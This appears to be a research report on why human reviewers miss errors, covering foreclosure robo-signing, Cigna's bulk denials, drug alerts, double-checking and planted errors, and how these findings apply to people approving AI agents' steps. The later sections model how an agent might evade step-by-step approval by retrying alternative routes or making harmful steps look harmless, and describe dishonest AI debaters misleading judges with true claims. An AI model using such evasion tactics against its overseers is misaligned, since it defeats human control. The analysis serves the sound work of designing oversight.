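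In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), the GMAC team leader said he compared the main figures with the company's computer system "in general terms". He did not read the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached, and he relied on outside lawyers for the accuracy of the documents.

Managers at Wells Fargo knew that employees were not reading the affidavits. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), signers told senior managers that they could not handle the workload, but in March 2008 the bank cut the processing time from 5–7 days to 1–2. A mid-level manager later had her staff read and verify each affidavit to show how many people the job required. She planned to do this for two weeks, but a backlog built up within days and her superiors ordered her to stop.

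The practice came to light because lawyers questioned signers under oath. The OneWest vice-president testified in July 2009 and the GMAC team leader in December 2009, but the large servicers did not suspend foreclosures until autumn 2010. By then Thomas Cox, a retired lender's lawyer working for free, had questioned the team leader again on behalf of a Maine homeowner. When Cox took the case, the court had already approved the foreclosure and only had to settle the amount owed, according to ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*.

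Jordan reported in the Press Herald that the judge found the affidavit was submitted in bad faith and awarded the homeowner's lawyers nearly $24,000. The judge dismissed the foreclosure but left the lender free to file again with proper papers. Maine's highest court upheld the decision not to hold GMAC in contempt, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*.

### What the affidavits got wrong

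Auditors found many errors in the affidavits, but most of the errors they could measure were small. The HUD Office of Inspector General checked the arithmetic in seven Bank of America affidavits and found interest errors of $16 to $470, though the loan balance was right in all seven (*Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*, 2012). The office also examined 36 affidavits at JPMorgan Chase. The bank could document the amounts owed in only four, and three of those were inaccurate (*JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*, 2012).

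The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 mortgage servicers, all for borrowers who were seriously behind on their payments. Where the affidavit and the servicer's records disagreed, the difference was typically under $500, and in nearly half of these cases it went against the borrower. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or been approved for a trial of lower payments. The regulators had picked some files because of complaints and others on their own judgment, and said they could not estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful.

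Regulators therefore ordered the servicers to hire consultants for a much larger review, but ended most of it early, in January 2013. The Federal Reserve reported that the consultants had by then completed about 14% of the files and found errors that had cost the borrower money in about 4.5% of those. The American Bankruptcy Institute gives rates of more than 11% for Wells Fargo and 9% for Bank of America. The New York Times' *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures* gives a rate of about 24% for an unnamed bank that had completed far more reviews.

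None of these figures measures how often the signers missed errors. The consultants also looked for problems such as mishandled requests for lower payments, which a signer might not have found even by checking every figure in the affidavit.

In 2012, the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to and to review reliable evidence that the borrower had defaulted.

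### Cigna's claim denials

Unlike the employees in the mortgage cases, who signed documents that other people had prepared, doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed off on decisions prepared by a computer. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX, which compares each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. If they don't match, the system marks the claim for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so a Cigna doctor then signs the denial.

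According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in bulk in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours.

If doctors approve every denial, the number of wrong ones depends entirely on how accurate the list is. If it were right 99% of the time, about 3,000 of the 300,000 denials would be wrong, and at 90%, about 30,000 would be. ProPublica's report gives no error rate, but it describes in detail one denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

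Former Cigna doctors told reporters that they had used the company's system for reviewing claims to reject them quickly, and a former executive who helped design the system said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It also said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

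ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, wrote to Cigna demanding information. Her letter noted that about 80% of certain other Cigna denials were overturned, but those were denials of requests for approval before treatment, so the figure is weak evidence about PXDX. Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the denials were lawful.

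### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible dangers, such as an allergy or a harmful combination of drugs, but doctors can override the alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

The software records each override, so nobody had to expose this practice. Researchers can also ask experts to read the patient's notes and judge whether the doctor was right to override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), another systematic review, covered 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

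One large study shows how little the override rate reveals. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts raised by about two million prescriptions. Doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and experts judged about half of the overrides appropriate. But the results varied greatly by type of alert:

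| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors dismissed allergy warnings and kidney-function warnings equally often. They were usually right to dismiss the allergy warnings, perhaps because many of the patients had already taken the drug safely, but usually wrong to dismiss the kidney-function ones. An override rate therefore doesn't show how often doctors were wrong to dismiss a warning, just as an approval rate doesn't show what share of the bad files reviewers missed.

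Dismissing most alerts can be sensible when a system raises too many poor ones. In an intensive care study by Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), experts judged 82% of 2,448 alert overrides appropriate. But actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 16 in every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with about 3 in 100 appropriate ones.

Removing poor alerts is probably the best remedy here, because doctors would have fewer to read and more reason to read them. In 2013 an expert panel listed 33 drug interactions for which it thought alerts should no longer interrupt doctors. A similar cut would not have helped at the mortgage servicers, because signers had to vouch for every file.

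### How a check becomes a signature

In the mortgage and insurance cases, bulk approval usually began with a production target or more files than staff could read. Bank of America's recorded volume rose from 4,000 documents in November 2009 to more than 64,000 the following April. Its staff had production standards, such as 49 affidavits an hour. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. Bulk approval did not require formal quotas, however. The GMAC team leader testified that his pay did not depend on volume, yet he had about 400 new documents to sign every day.

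Signers faced no consequences for signing a bad file, because hardly anyone tracked how often it happened. Bank of America's quality-control staff testified that they focused on whether the name stamps were straight and legible. JPMorgan Chase closed its quality-control division in 2008, as foreclosures were rising.

Stopping to read the files, on the other hand, produced a backlog at Wells Fargo within days. At JPMorgan Chase, an employee who prepared affidavits said she sought out the supervisors who would sign them quickest. If many employees do this, the least careful checkers end up with the most files, even if no manager intends it.

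Former Cigna executives said that an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PXDX list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so these denials would save money only if nobody read the files.

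Wrong decisions were also unlikely to be discovered. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 unchallenged. According to PBS, US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. A company that counted successful appeals as its errors would therefore find very few, even if its list was poor.

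Finally, signers assumed that someone else had checked the file. A Bank of America manager said she trusted the figures because a vice-president had told her they were verified. Staff in India were supposed to verify them, but employees could not explain how. At GMAC, the team leader relied on the outside lawyers, and his own staff did not verify the figures either.

Trust like this can be reasonable if someone tests it. OneWest used to recheck the figures in every affidavit of debt, but cut this to 10% because it found few errors. About 1,000 documents of all kinds arrived each day, so a 10% sample could still have revealed a sharp rise in errors. But it would have missed about 90% of the individual mistakes, and the vice-president who signed did not check the figures herself.

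A person approving an AI agent's steps can face most of these pressures at once, and the agent's earlier success gives them a reason to trust the next step. An employer would do more by allowing time for each check and measuring how many errors get through than by telling people to be more careful, which would leave all of this in place.

### How far these cases can be generalised

Investigators looked at these servicers and at Cigna because something seemed to have gone wrong. Nobody has counted the institutions that had similar workloads and kept reading their files, so these cases can't show how often such pressures lead people to sign files without checking them.

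The evidence is also incomplete. Bank of America supplied data on only about a third of its foreclosures on government-insured loans. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes how 18 employees of Ally, as GMAC had been renamed, avoided testifying by citing their right not to incriminate themselves. Much of what is known about Ally comes from one man's testimony.

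Case reports rarely show how many of the approved files were wrong. The drug-alert studies give better evidence because experts re-examined samples of the decisions. A regulator could do the same at Cigna by having doctors re-examine 400 denials chosen at random from the 300,000. They could then estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

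## Second checkers, planted errors and AI assistance

An employer whose checkers miss too many errors will probably first consider adding a second checker. Real pairs seldom do as well as they would if their misses were unrelated. In that ideal case, two people who each missed 25% of the bad items would together let only about 6% through (25% × 25%).

### How far misses overlap

One reason is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose checkers miss 5% of easy errors and 45% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each person misses 25% of all errors, but two people working separately will both miss about 10%, nearly all of them hard ones. If nobody on the staff knows to look for a certain error, adding more checkers with the same knowledge won't catch it.

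People also check less carefully when they know someone else will check, which psychologists call social loafing. In an extreme case, the mortgage signers assumed that colleagues or outside lawyers had verified the figures.

Swain and Guttmann gave engineers five levels of dependence for estimating this overlap. Each level has a formula for how often the second checker misses an error that the first missed. In the table, N is the second checker's ordinary miss rate, and the last two columns assume that both people normally miss 25% of errors.

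| Dependence | Formula | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 25% | 6% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 29% | 7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 36% | 9% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 63% | 16% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 25% |

At zero dependence, the second checker catches three-quarters of the errors that the first missed, but at high dependence only three-eighths. Analysts have to choose the level of dependence by judgment, and the formulas are only conventions. For example, the formula for high dependence implies that someone who never misses an error when working alone would still miss half of the errors a colleague had missed.

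Repeating the check only when the first checker feels unsure takes less work than repeating every check, but it did not work well when See tried it in the weapons-parts experiment. It can help only if people doubt the decisions they got wrong, and an inspector who never noticed a crack has no reason to feel unsure. Most of the people who failed in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues were confident in their work, so this rule would have missed most of those failures.

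### Code inspection teams of one, two and four

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports a test of team size at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, the researchers assigned each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, to a team of one, two or four reviewers. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers and sent some of the code to two separate teams.

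Pairs of reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than single reviewers did. Teams of four found no more than pairs, although they used significantly more working hours. Splitting four reviewers into two separate pairs did not help either.

This is puzzling, because in the typical team no two members found the same defect while reading alone. Members of large teams also found about as many defects each as members of small teams, so a team of four should have found roughly twice as many as a pair. Porter and colleagues suspect that the cause was the meetings where each team decided which reported defects were real. Teams of four rejected a larger share of the reports, possibly including some real defects. If so, an employer should be careful about letting a group overrule one member's objection.

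The experiment is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The researchers stopped using single reviewers after seven inspections because the results were poor, and only 13 inspections had four reviewers. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the results show how many defects reviewers found but not what share of the defects they found. There were also few real defects to count, since only 13% of the issues reviewers noted while preparing affected how the program worked.

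Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) found in a second analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, that differences between reviewers, code authors and pieces of code explained much more of the variation in defects found than team structure did. They concluded that better ways of finding defects would help more than reorganising teams.

### Nurses checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this practice, led by the Australian health researcher Johanna Westbrook, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In two-hour simulations, the nurses gave medicines with planted errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. They worked alone for some sets of medicines and in pairs for others, with each nurse in a pair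 checking every detail separately.

| | Hit rate, one nurse | Hit rate, two nurses checking independently |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The second check caught only about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed, which is almost exactly what Swain and Guttmann's formula gives for high dependence. If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89% of the errors.

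Social loafing was part of the reason. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. If that figure is a simple ratio, they caught about 58% of errors as first checkers, and their partners then caught only about a fifth of the rest. However, the differences between the two experience groups are based on fewer errors than the overall result, so they are weak evidence that only experienced staff benefit from a second check.

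The independent check also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring it and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. Westbrook reports that nurses working in pairs were 10% less likely to spot planted errors. This figure presumably applies to each nurse in a pair, because the pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone.

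Hospital wards seldom achieve even the modest gain seen in the trial. In an earlier study, Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses did one for only 1% of these. In 93% of cases they shared information while checking, for instance by naming the drug, so the second nurse was likely to see what the first had led them to expect. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one.

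That comparison could have missed a benefit from shared checks. Only 231 of the doses had an incomplete check or none, and the margin of error includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. When double-checking was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses that nurses chose to double-check, compared with 37 per 100 for the others. The nurses may have chosen the doses where a second check was most useful, or those who asked for one may have been more careful anyway.

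Nurses had practical reasons for cutting the check short. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found obstacles including interruptions, time pressure and having no second nurse nearby. Repetition also makes the check seem pointless. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes a nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Someone who has approved the same command 50 times could reason the same way.

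The type of error also matters. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives results from a simulated emergency in which nurses faced a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Nurses could see the wrong vial from its label, but they had to do a calculation to find the wrong dose. A single check caught the wrong vial 54% of the time, and a double check caught it every time. A single check caught the wrong dose 9% of the time, and a double check caught it 33% of the time. Each group had only about 20 pairs of nurses, so these rates are rough.

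*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review from 2020, found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its double-checking requirement and saw no increase in reported errors over 40 months. This is limited reassurance, because staff can't report errors that nobody notices.

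### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening comes much closer to independence, because two readers can examine the same images at different times. In the Norwegian records studied by Backmann and colleagues, an individual radiologist flagged between 82% and 89% of the cancers that at least one of the pair had flagged, depending on the position in the batch. The second reader therefore added roughly 11 to 18 of every 100 cancers found. The gain over one reader working alone might be smaller, since a radiologist with no partner might read more carefully.

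These figures don't measure how many cancers both readers missed. If the readers' misses were unrelated, a pair who each caught 87% would together miss fewer than 2%. But in the English records, screening failed to find about a fifth of the cancers diagnosed within three years, and nobody knows how many of those the two readers overlooked. An employer who compares two checkers' decisions has the same problem, because their disagreements reveal only the errors that one of them caught.

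Laboratory results on adding a second searcher are mixed. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets. A later study by Kunar and colleagues found that a second searcher did reduce the low-prevalence effect. Tiredness does not seem to be the main cause of shared misses in screening, because having the two readers in English screening work in opposite orders did not increase the number of cancers found.

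### Planting errors to keep checkers alert

Many countries require airports to insert fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was planted. Managers use the results to measure each screener's hit rate, and screeners who fall below the standard must take more training. Airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports without it, but the detailed performance data are secret, so outside researchers can't tell how large or lasting the benefit is.

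The planted images might also reduce the low-prevalence effect by making threats seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this in January 2026 in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and a tenth of the displays contained one. The researchers then added 50 displays with known answers to 250 ordinary ones, and told the students after each added display whether they had been right. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, whether the added displays came in one block or were scattered among the others. False alarms remained rare.

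But the benefit hardly spread to other targets. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, for example, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. In a later experiment with 81 students, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%:

| | Hit rate without planted targets | Hit rate with planted targets |
|---|---|---|
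| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% (not significant) |

Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often. They did not examine more of each display when there were planted targets. A company that planted SQL injections in its code might therefore train reviewers to find SQL injections without making them any better at finding unchecked numbers. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a wide variety of threats might teach people to look for a whole category, but they have not tested this.

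Feedback was not essential, but students who received it did better overall. It seemed to help most with the letter planted less often, perhaps because people who miss a planted target and aren't told do not learn that such targets exist.

Chen and Howe asked whether planted targets would be a better use of time than a second reader. In one arrangement, two volunteers searched every image and a third settled any disagreement. In the other, one volunteer searched each image and used the time saved to search images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. A reviewer then checked whatever the volunteer flagged.

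The volunteers with planted targets probably caught more of the real ones, but probably also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from non-targets, even in a second experiment with targets that looked more like tumours. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But each experiment had only seven pairs of initial searchers, too few to show that the two methods were equally good. An employer who mainly wanted fewer misses might also accept a lower threshold for reporting a target and more false alarms.

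When real errors are very rare, raising their prevalence takes many planted ones. If one step in 1,000 is bad, an employer would have to add about 52 bad steps per 1,000 to raise the prevalence to 5%, and about 780 to reach the 44% in Chen and Howe's experiments. Fewer planted errors are still useful for measuring performance. A checker who caught 40 out of 50 would have an estimated hit rate of 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones. The employer would also have to make sure that a planted command never ran if somebody approved it.

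### Remedies that failed

Several simpler remedies have done little about the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list some of them:

- Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect.
- Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough.
- Presenting half of the items at a time did not help, much as splitting a code change did not help reviewers find more bugs.
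- Filming people while they searched improved detection in general, but rare targets still suffered as much as before.

Adding harmless decoys does not help people find rare targets if the decoys differ too much from those targets. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of bags, and people still missed guns that appeared in 1%.

The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this means flagging something in every display, which would bring an airport to a halt. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

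### AI help for people checking code

AI systems could be better second checkers than people because they do not get tired and may notice different things. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the code, but also flagged bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and flagged fewer false ones. Current models are much more capable, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

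AI comments can also narrow a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues gave some of their 29 experienced programmers an AI-written review to start from. These programmers accepted most of the problems the AI had identified and concentrated on the lines it had pointed to. They saved no time, and the extra problems they reported were minor. Reviewers with AI help may therefore be less likely to examine a bug in lines the AI did not mention than reviewers working without it.

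AI suggestions can also add to the reviewer's work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI model wrote code to fix the problems that reviewers had raised. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them too. The delay disappeared when Meta hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them. The trial measured review time but not the share of bugs caught, so it does not show whether the longer reviews were more thorough or just had more code to cover.

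Using several AI reviewers does not guarantee independent checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with one planted bug in each of five functions. Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, but detection ranged from 0% to 100% when recognising the bug required knowing what the function was for. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, and all five runs of the same model missed the bug, complained about a different issue and declared the code correct.

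Detection rates in a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the family. Different models may therefore catch some of the bugs that others miss, but a written specification is probably more useful when the code alone does not show what it should do.

People and AI systems can also miss the same items. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. People therefore helped least with the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands looked harmless.

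### AI help for people reading mammograms

The best trial of AI assistance is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden either to ordinary breast screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system gave each woman's images a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

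| | Two radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| Hit rate | 74% | 81% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The hit rate rose without a matching rise in false alarms, so the improvement probably came from better discrimination and not just a lower threshold. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

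The benefit to patients may be smaller than the hit rate suggests. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, and that smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have been caught at the next screening or would never have caused harm.

A good average result can also hide cases where the AI makes people perform worse. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues tested readers on mammograms that included an unusually large number of cancers on which an older detection program had failed. On average, the 20 readers who saw the program's output found a smaller share of the cancers than the 19 who did not. The gap was widest for cancers the program had failed to mark correctly, which suggests that people took the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

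Wrong advice can mislead experts as well. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy dropped from 82% to 46%.

See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor, which may worsen the vigilance decrement. One way to reduce this risk is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. They would then have to search the whole item themselves, but they would lose any time the AI might have saved.

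### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by how good the evidence is that they raise the hit rate, not by the size of the gain.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI support for mammogram readers | Large randomised trial: hit rate up from 74% to 81% | May not carry over to other work |
| 2 | A second checker who works independently | Randomised trial with nurses: hit rate up from 66% to 78% | Gain may depend on experience, and people rarely stay independent at work |
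| 3 | Planted errors | Four laboratory experiments, with gains of 6 to 8 points in two of them | Gain largely limited to errors like the planted ones |
| 4 | AI comments for code reviewers | Experiments in which AI found many bugs | Reviewers may neglect whatever the AI does not flag |
| 5 | A second checker who is told what the first found | Hospital observations showing no clear benefit | A modest benefit remains possible |
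| 6 | Forced delays, split displays and rechecks of doubtful items | Experiments in which they did little | Might work better for other tasks |

The ranking could be different for someone approving an AI agent's steps. AI support for code review might rank much higher if researchers tested current models properly. Kamalı and colleagues call for trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and that measure whether reviewers catch more of the important problems. The AI-only group is needed to tell whether the person adds anything.

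Telling people what to look for costs far less than any of the top four measures. One sentence of instruction made a large difference in the security experiment by Braz and colleagues. An employer could reasonably start with such an instruction, then ask a second checker to look for a different danger, so that the two are less likely to miss the same errors.

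## How errors add up over thousands of checked steps

The miss rates so far are for single decisions. A simple model gives a first estimate of how many errors a person will miss over thousands of decisions.

Suppose the work has n steps and each is bad with probability p, which is the prevalence. The checker lets a bad step through with probability m, the miss rate. Suppose also that the steps are independent of one another and that the AI system correctly repairs every bad step the checker rejects. Each step then has a probability of p × m of leaving an escaped error, so:

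expected number of escaped errors = npm

chance that no error escapes = (1 − pm)ⁿ

If an AI system has a 1% chance of making an error at each of 5,000 steps, it makes 50 errors on average. A checker who misses 25% of errors, the middle of the usual range for industrial inspectors, would miss an average of 12.5 of them. The chance that the checker misses none is (1 − 0.0025)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in a million.

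The check has removed three-quarters of the errors, which may be enough for a company, but it gives almost no assurance that it caught every error. The table shows the same calculation for other miss rates.

| Miss rate | Where the figure comes from | Expected escapes | Chance that none escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | Anthropic's testers, shown a dangerous command | 43 | Practically zero |
| 50% | The better results for people reading code | 25 | Practically zero |
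| 25% | Typical industrial inspection | 12.5 | 4 in a million |
| 1.4% | Needed for an even chance of a clean result | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.1% | Needed for a 95% chance of a clean result | 0.05 | 95% |

The lowest miss rate that Swain and Guttmann gave for the simplest slips is 0.1%. No group in the experiments on code, spreadsheets or commands came close to a rate that low.

A more accurate AI system would reduce the number of missed errors, but by less than the formula suggests, because p and m are linked. If errors became ten times rarer, the system would make 5, and people would miss 1.25 of them at the same miss rate. But the low-prevalence effect would probably raise the miss rate. If it rose to 50%, people would miss 2.5 errors, a fifth of the number originally missed instead of a tenth.

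The assumption about repairs matters less. If the system retried each rejected step and was still wrong 1% of the time, about 13.3 errors would escape instead of 12.5.

### More checkers and what they cost

Five people who each missed 25% of errors independently would together miss 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which is just low enough for a 95% chance of a clean result. But some errors are shared misses, which every checker overlooks for the same reason. The last two columns of this table assume that 5% of errors are shared misses and that each person still misses 25% overall.

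| Checkers | Escapes if misses are independent | Chance that none escapes | Escapes with 5% shared misses | Chance that none escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 4 in a million | 12.5 | 4 in a million |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4% | 4.6 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 46% | 2.9 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 2.5 | 8% |

An average of 2.5 errors escape no matter how many people the employer adds, and the chance of an error-free result never rises much above 8%. The 5% is an assumption, but the overlap among the nurses and spreadsheet checkers in earlier experiments suggests that it is not pessimistic.

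At 36 seconds a step, the median pace of the English mammogram readers, one person needs 50 hours to check 5,000 steps, and five people need a total of 250. With a false alarm rate of 5%, one person wrongly rejects about 250 of the 4,950 correct steps. If a single objection is enough to reject a step, five independent checkers would wrongly reject about 1,120.

The employer could require three of the five to object. That would cut the false alarms to about six but raise the combined miss rate from 0.1% to about 10%, so five errors would escape. The employer can therefore get the 95% chance of a clean result only by accepting that more than a fifth of the good work will be sent back.

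### Harmless errors and errors that spread

The model counts every escaped error equally, but in much ordinary work many of these errors do no harm and later tests catch others. If one escaped error in ten would cause real damage, and testing finds half of those in time, the expected number of damaging errors is about 0.6, compared with 12.5 escaped errors overall. The chance of having no damaging errors is then just over half, compared with a 4 in a million chance of having no escaped errors at all.

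It assumes that checkers miss serious errors as often as trivial ones, which may be too pessimistic if they concentrate on the riskiest steps.

An error can also spread to other results that depend on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI and withdrew three within a day. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that a single wrong sign in one proof had carried over into two others that relied on it. A count of missed errors would include this as one mistake, even though it invalidated three results.

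When one mistake causes many others, the expected number of missed errors can stay the same while the chance of a clean result rises sharply. Suppose the 50 bad steps come from an average of five mistaken assumptions, each of which spoils ten steps, and that a checker either catches an assumption everywhere it appears or misses it everywhere. The checker still misses 12.5 bad steps on average, but the chance of missing none rises from 4 in a million to about 29%, because there are on average only five independent mistakes to catch instead of 50. The expected number is therefore a more reliable guide than the figure of 4 in a million, which depends heavily on the errors being independent.

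### One fatal step, or a plan that needs several

Sometimes only one step in a task could do serious harm, such as a command that deletes a company's customer records. The checker misses that step with probability m, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000.

In practice m would probably be higher in the longer task, because one bad step in 5,000 is a prevalence of 0.02%, far below the prevalence in any of the pooled laboratory studies.

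A longer sequence of steps can also help the checker, because a harmful plan may need several steps that each look wrong, such as copying a password file, opening a connection to an unknown computer and sending the file. Suppose the plan needs k such steps and one rejection ends it. If the checker misses each of these steps with probability m, independently of the others, the plan succeeds with probability mᵏ.

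| Visible steps the plan needs | Miss rate 25% | Miss rate 86%, everyone equally attentive | Miss rate 86%, because 86% of people never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 64% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 48% | 86% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 23% | 86% |

The last two columns use the average miss rate from Anthropic's experiment, which didn't establish whether every tester read an occasional prompt or a few testers read them all. If every tester read an occasional prompt, a ten-step plan will probably fail, but if a few read them all, ten steps offer no more protection than one.

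The formula also depends on what happens after a rejection. The agent may take another route, as it did with one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed. Suppose an agent needs only one harmful step and can try five different versions of it. If the checker has a 25% chance of missing each version, at least one will get through 76% of the time. Having many checks protects against a plan with many steps only if somebody investigates the first rejection. If an agent deliberately made each step look harmless, the checker would have nothing to reject.

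### Faults that lie between the steps

The errors discussed so far each belong to a single step, but two steps can also look correct on their own and still conflict, as in the earlier pricing example, where one used cents and the other dollars. Someone who sees one step at a time will miss close to 100% of these errors, and so will extra checkers who see the same fragments.

A task with 5,000 steps has about 12.5 million pairs of steps. If one pair in a million clashed, the work would contain about 12 of these faults, as many as go undetected in the original example. Spending 36 seconds on each pair would take 125,000 hours, so someone has to check the work as a whole instead, for instance by running the finished program or comparing it with a written specification.

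An argument can also mislead when every claim in it is true. *Debate update*, by the AI safety researchers Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes experiments from 2020 on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims and pick one to dispute further, until they reach something simple enough for the judge to decide. In the experiments, people played all the roles. Dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were all true but misleading together, and their opponents could not object because they had to choose a single claim to attack. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to each round about whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer. A company could add a similar question to step-by-step approval, though someone would still need to understand the whole well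 enough to answer it.

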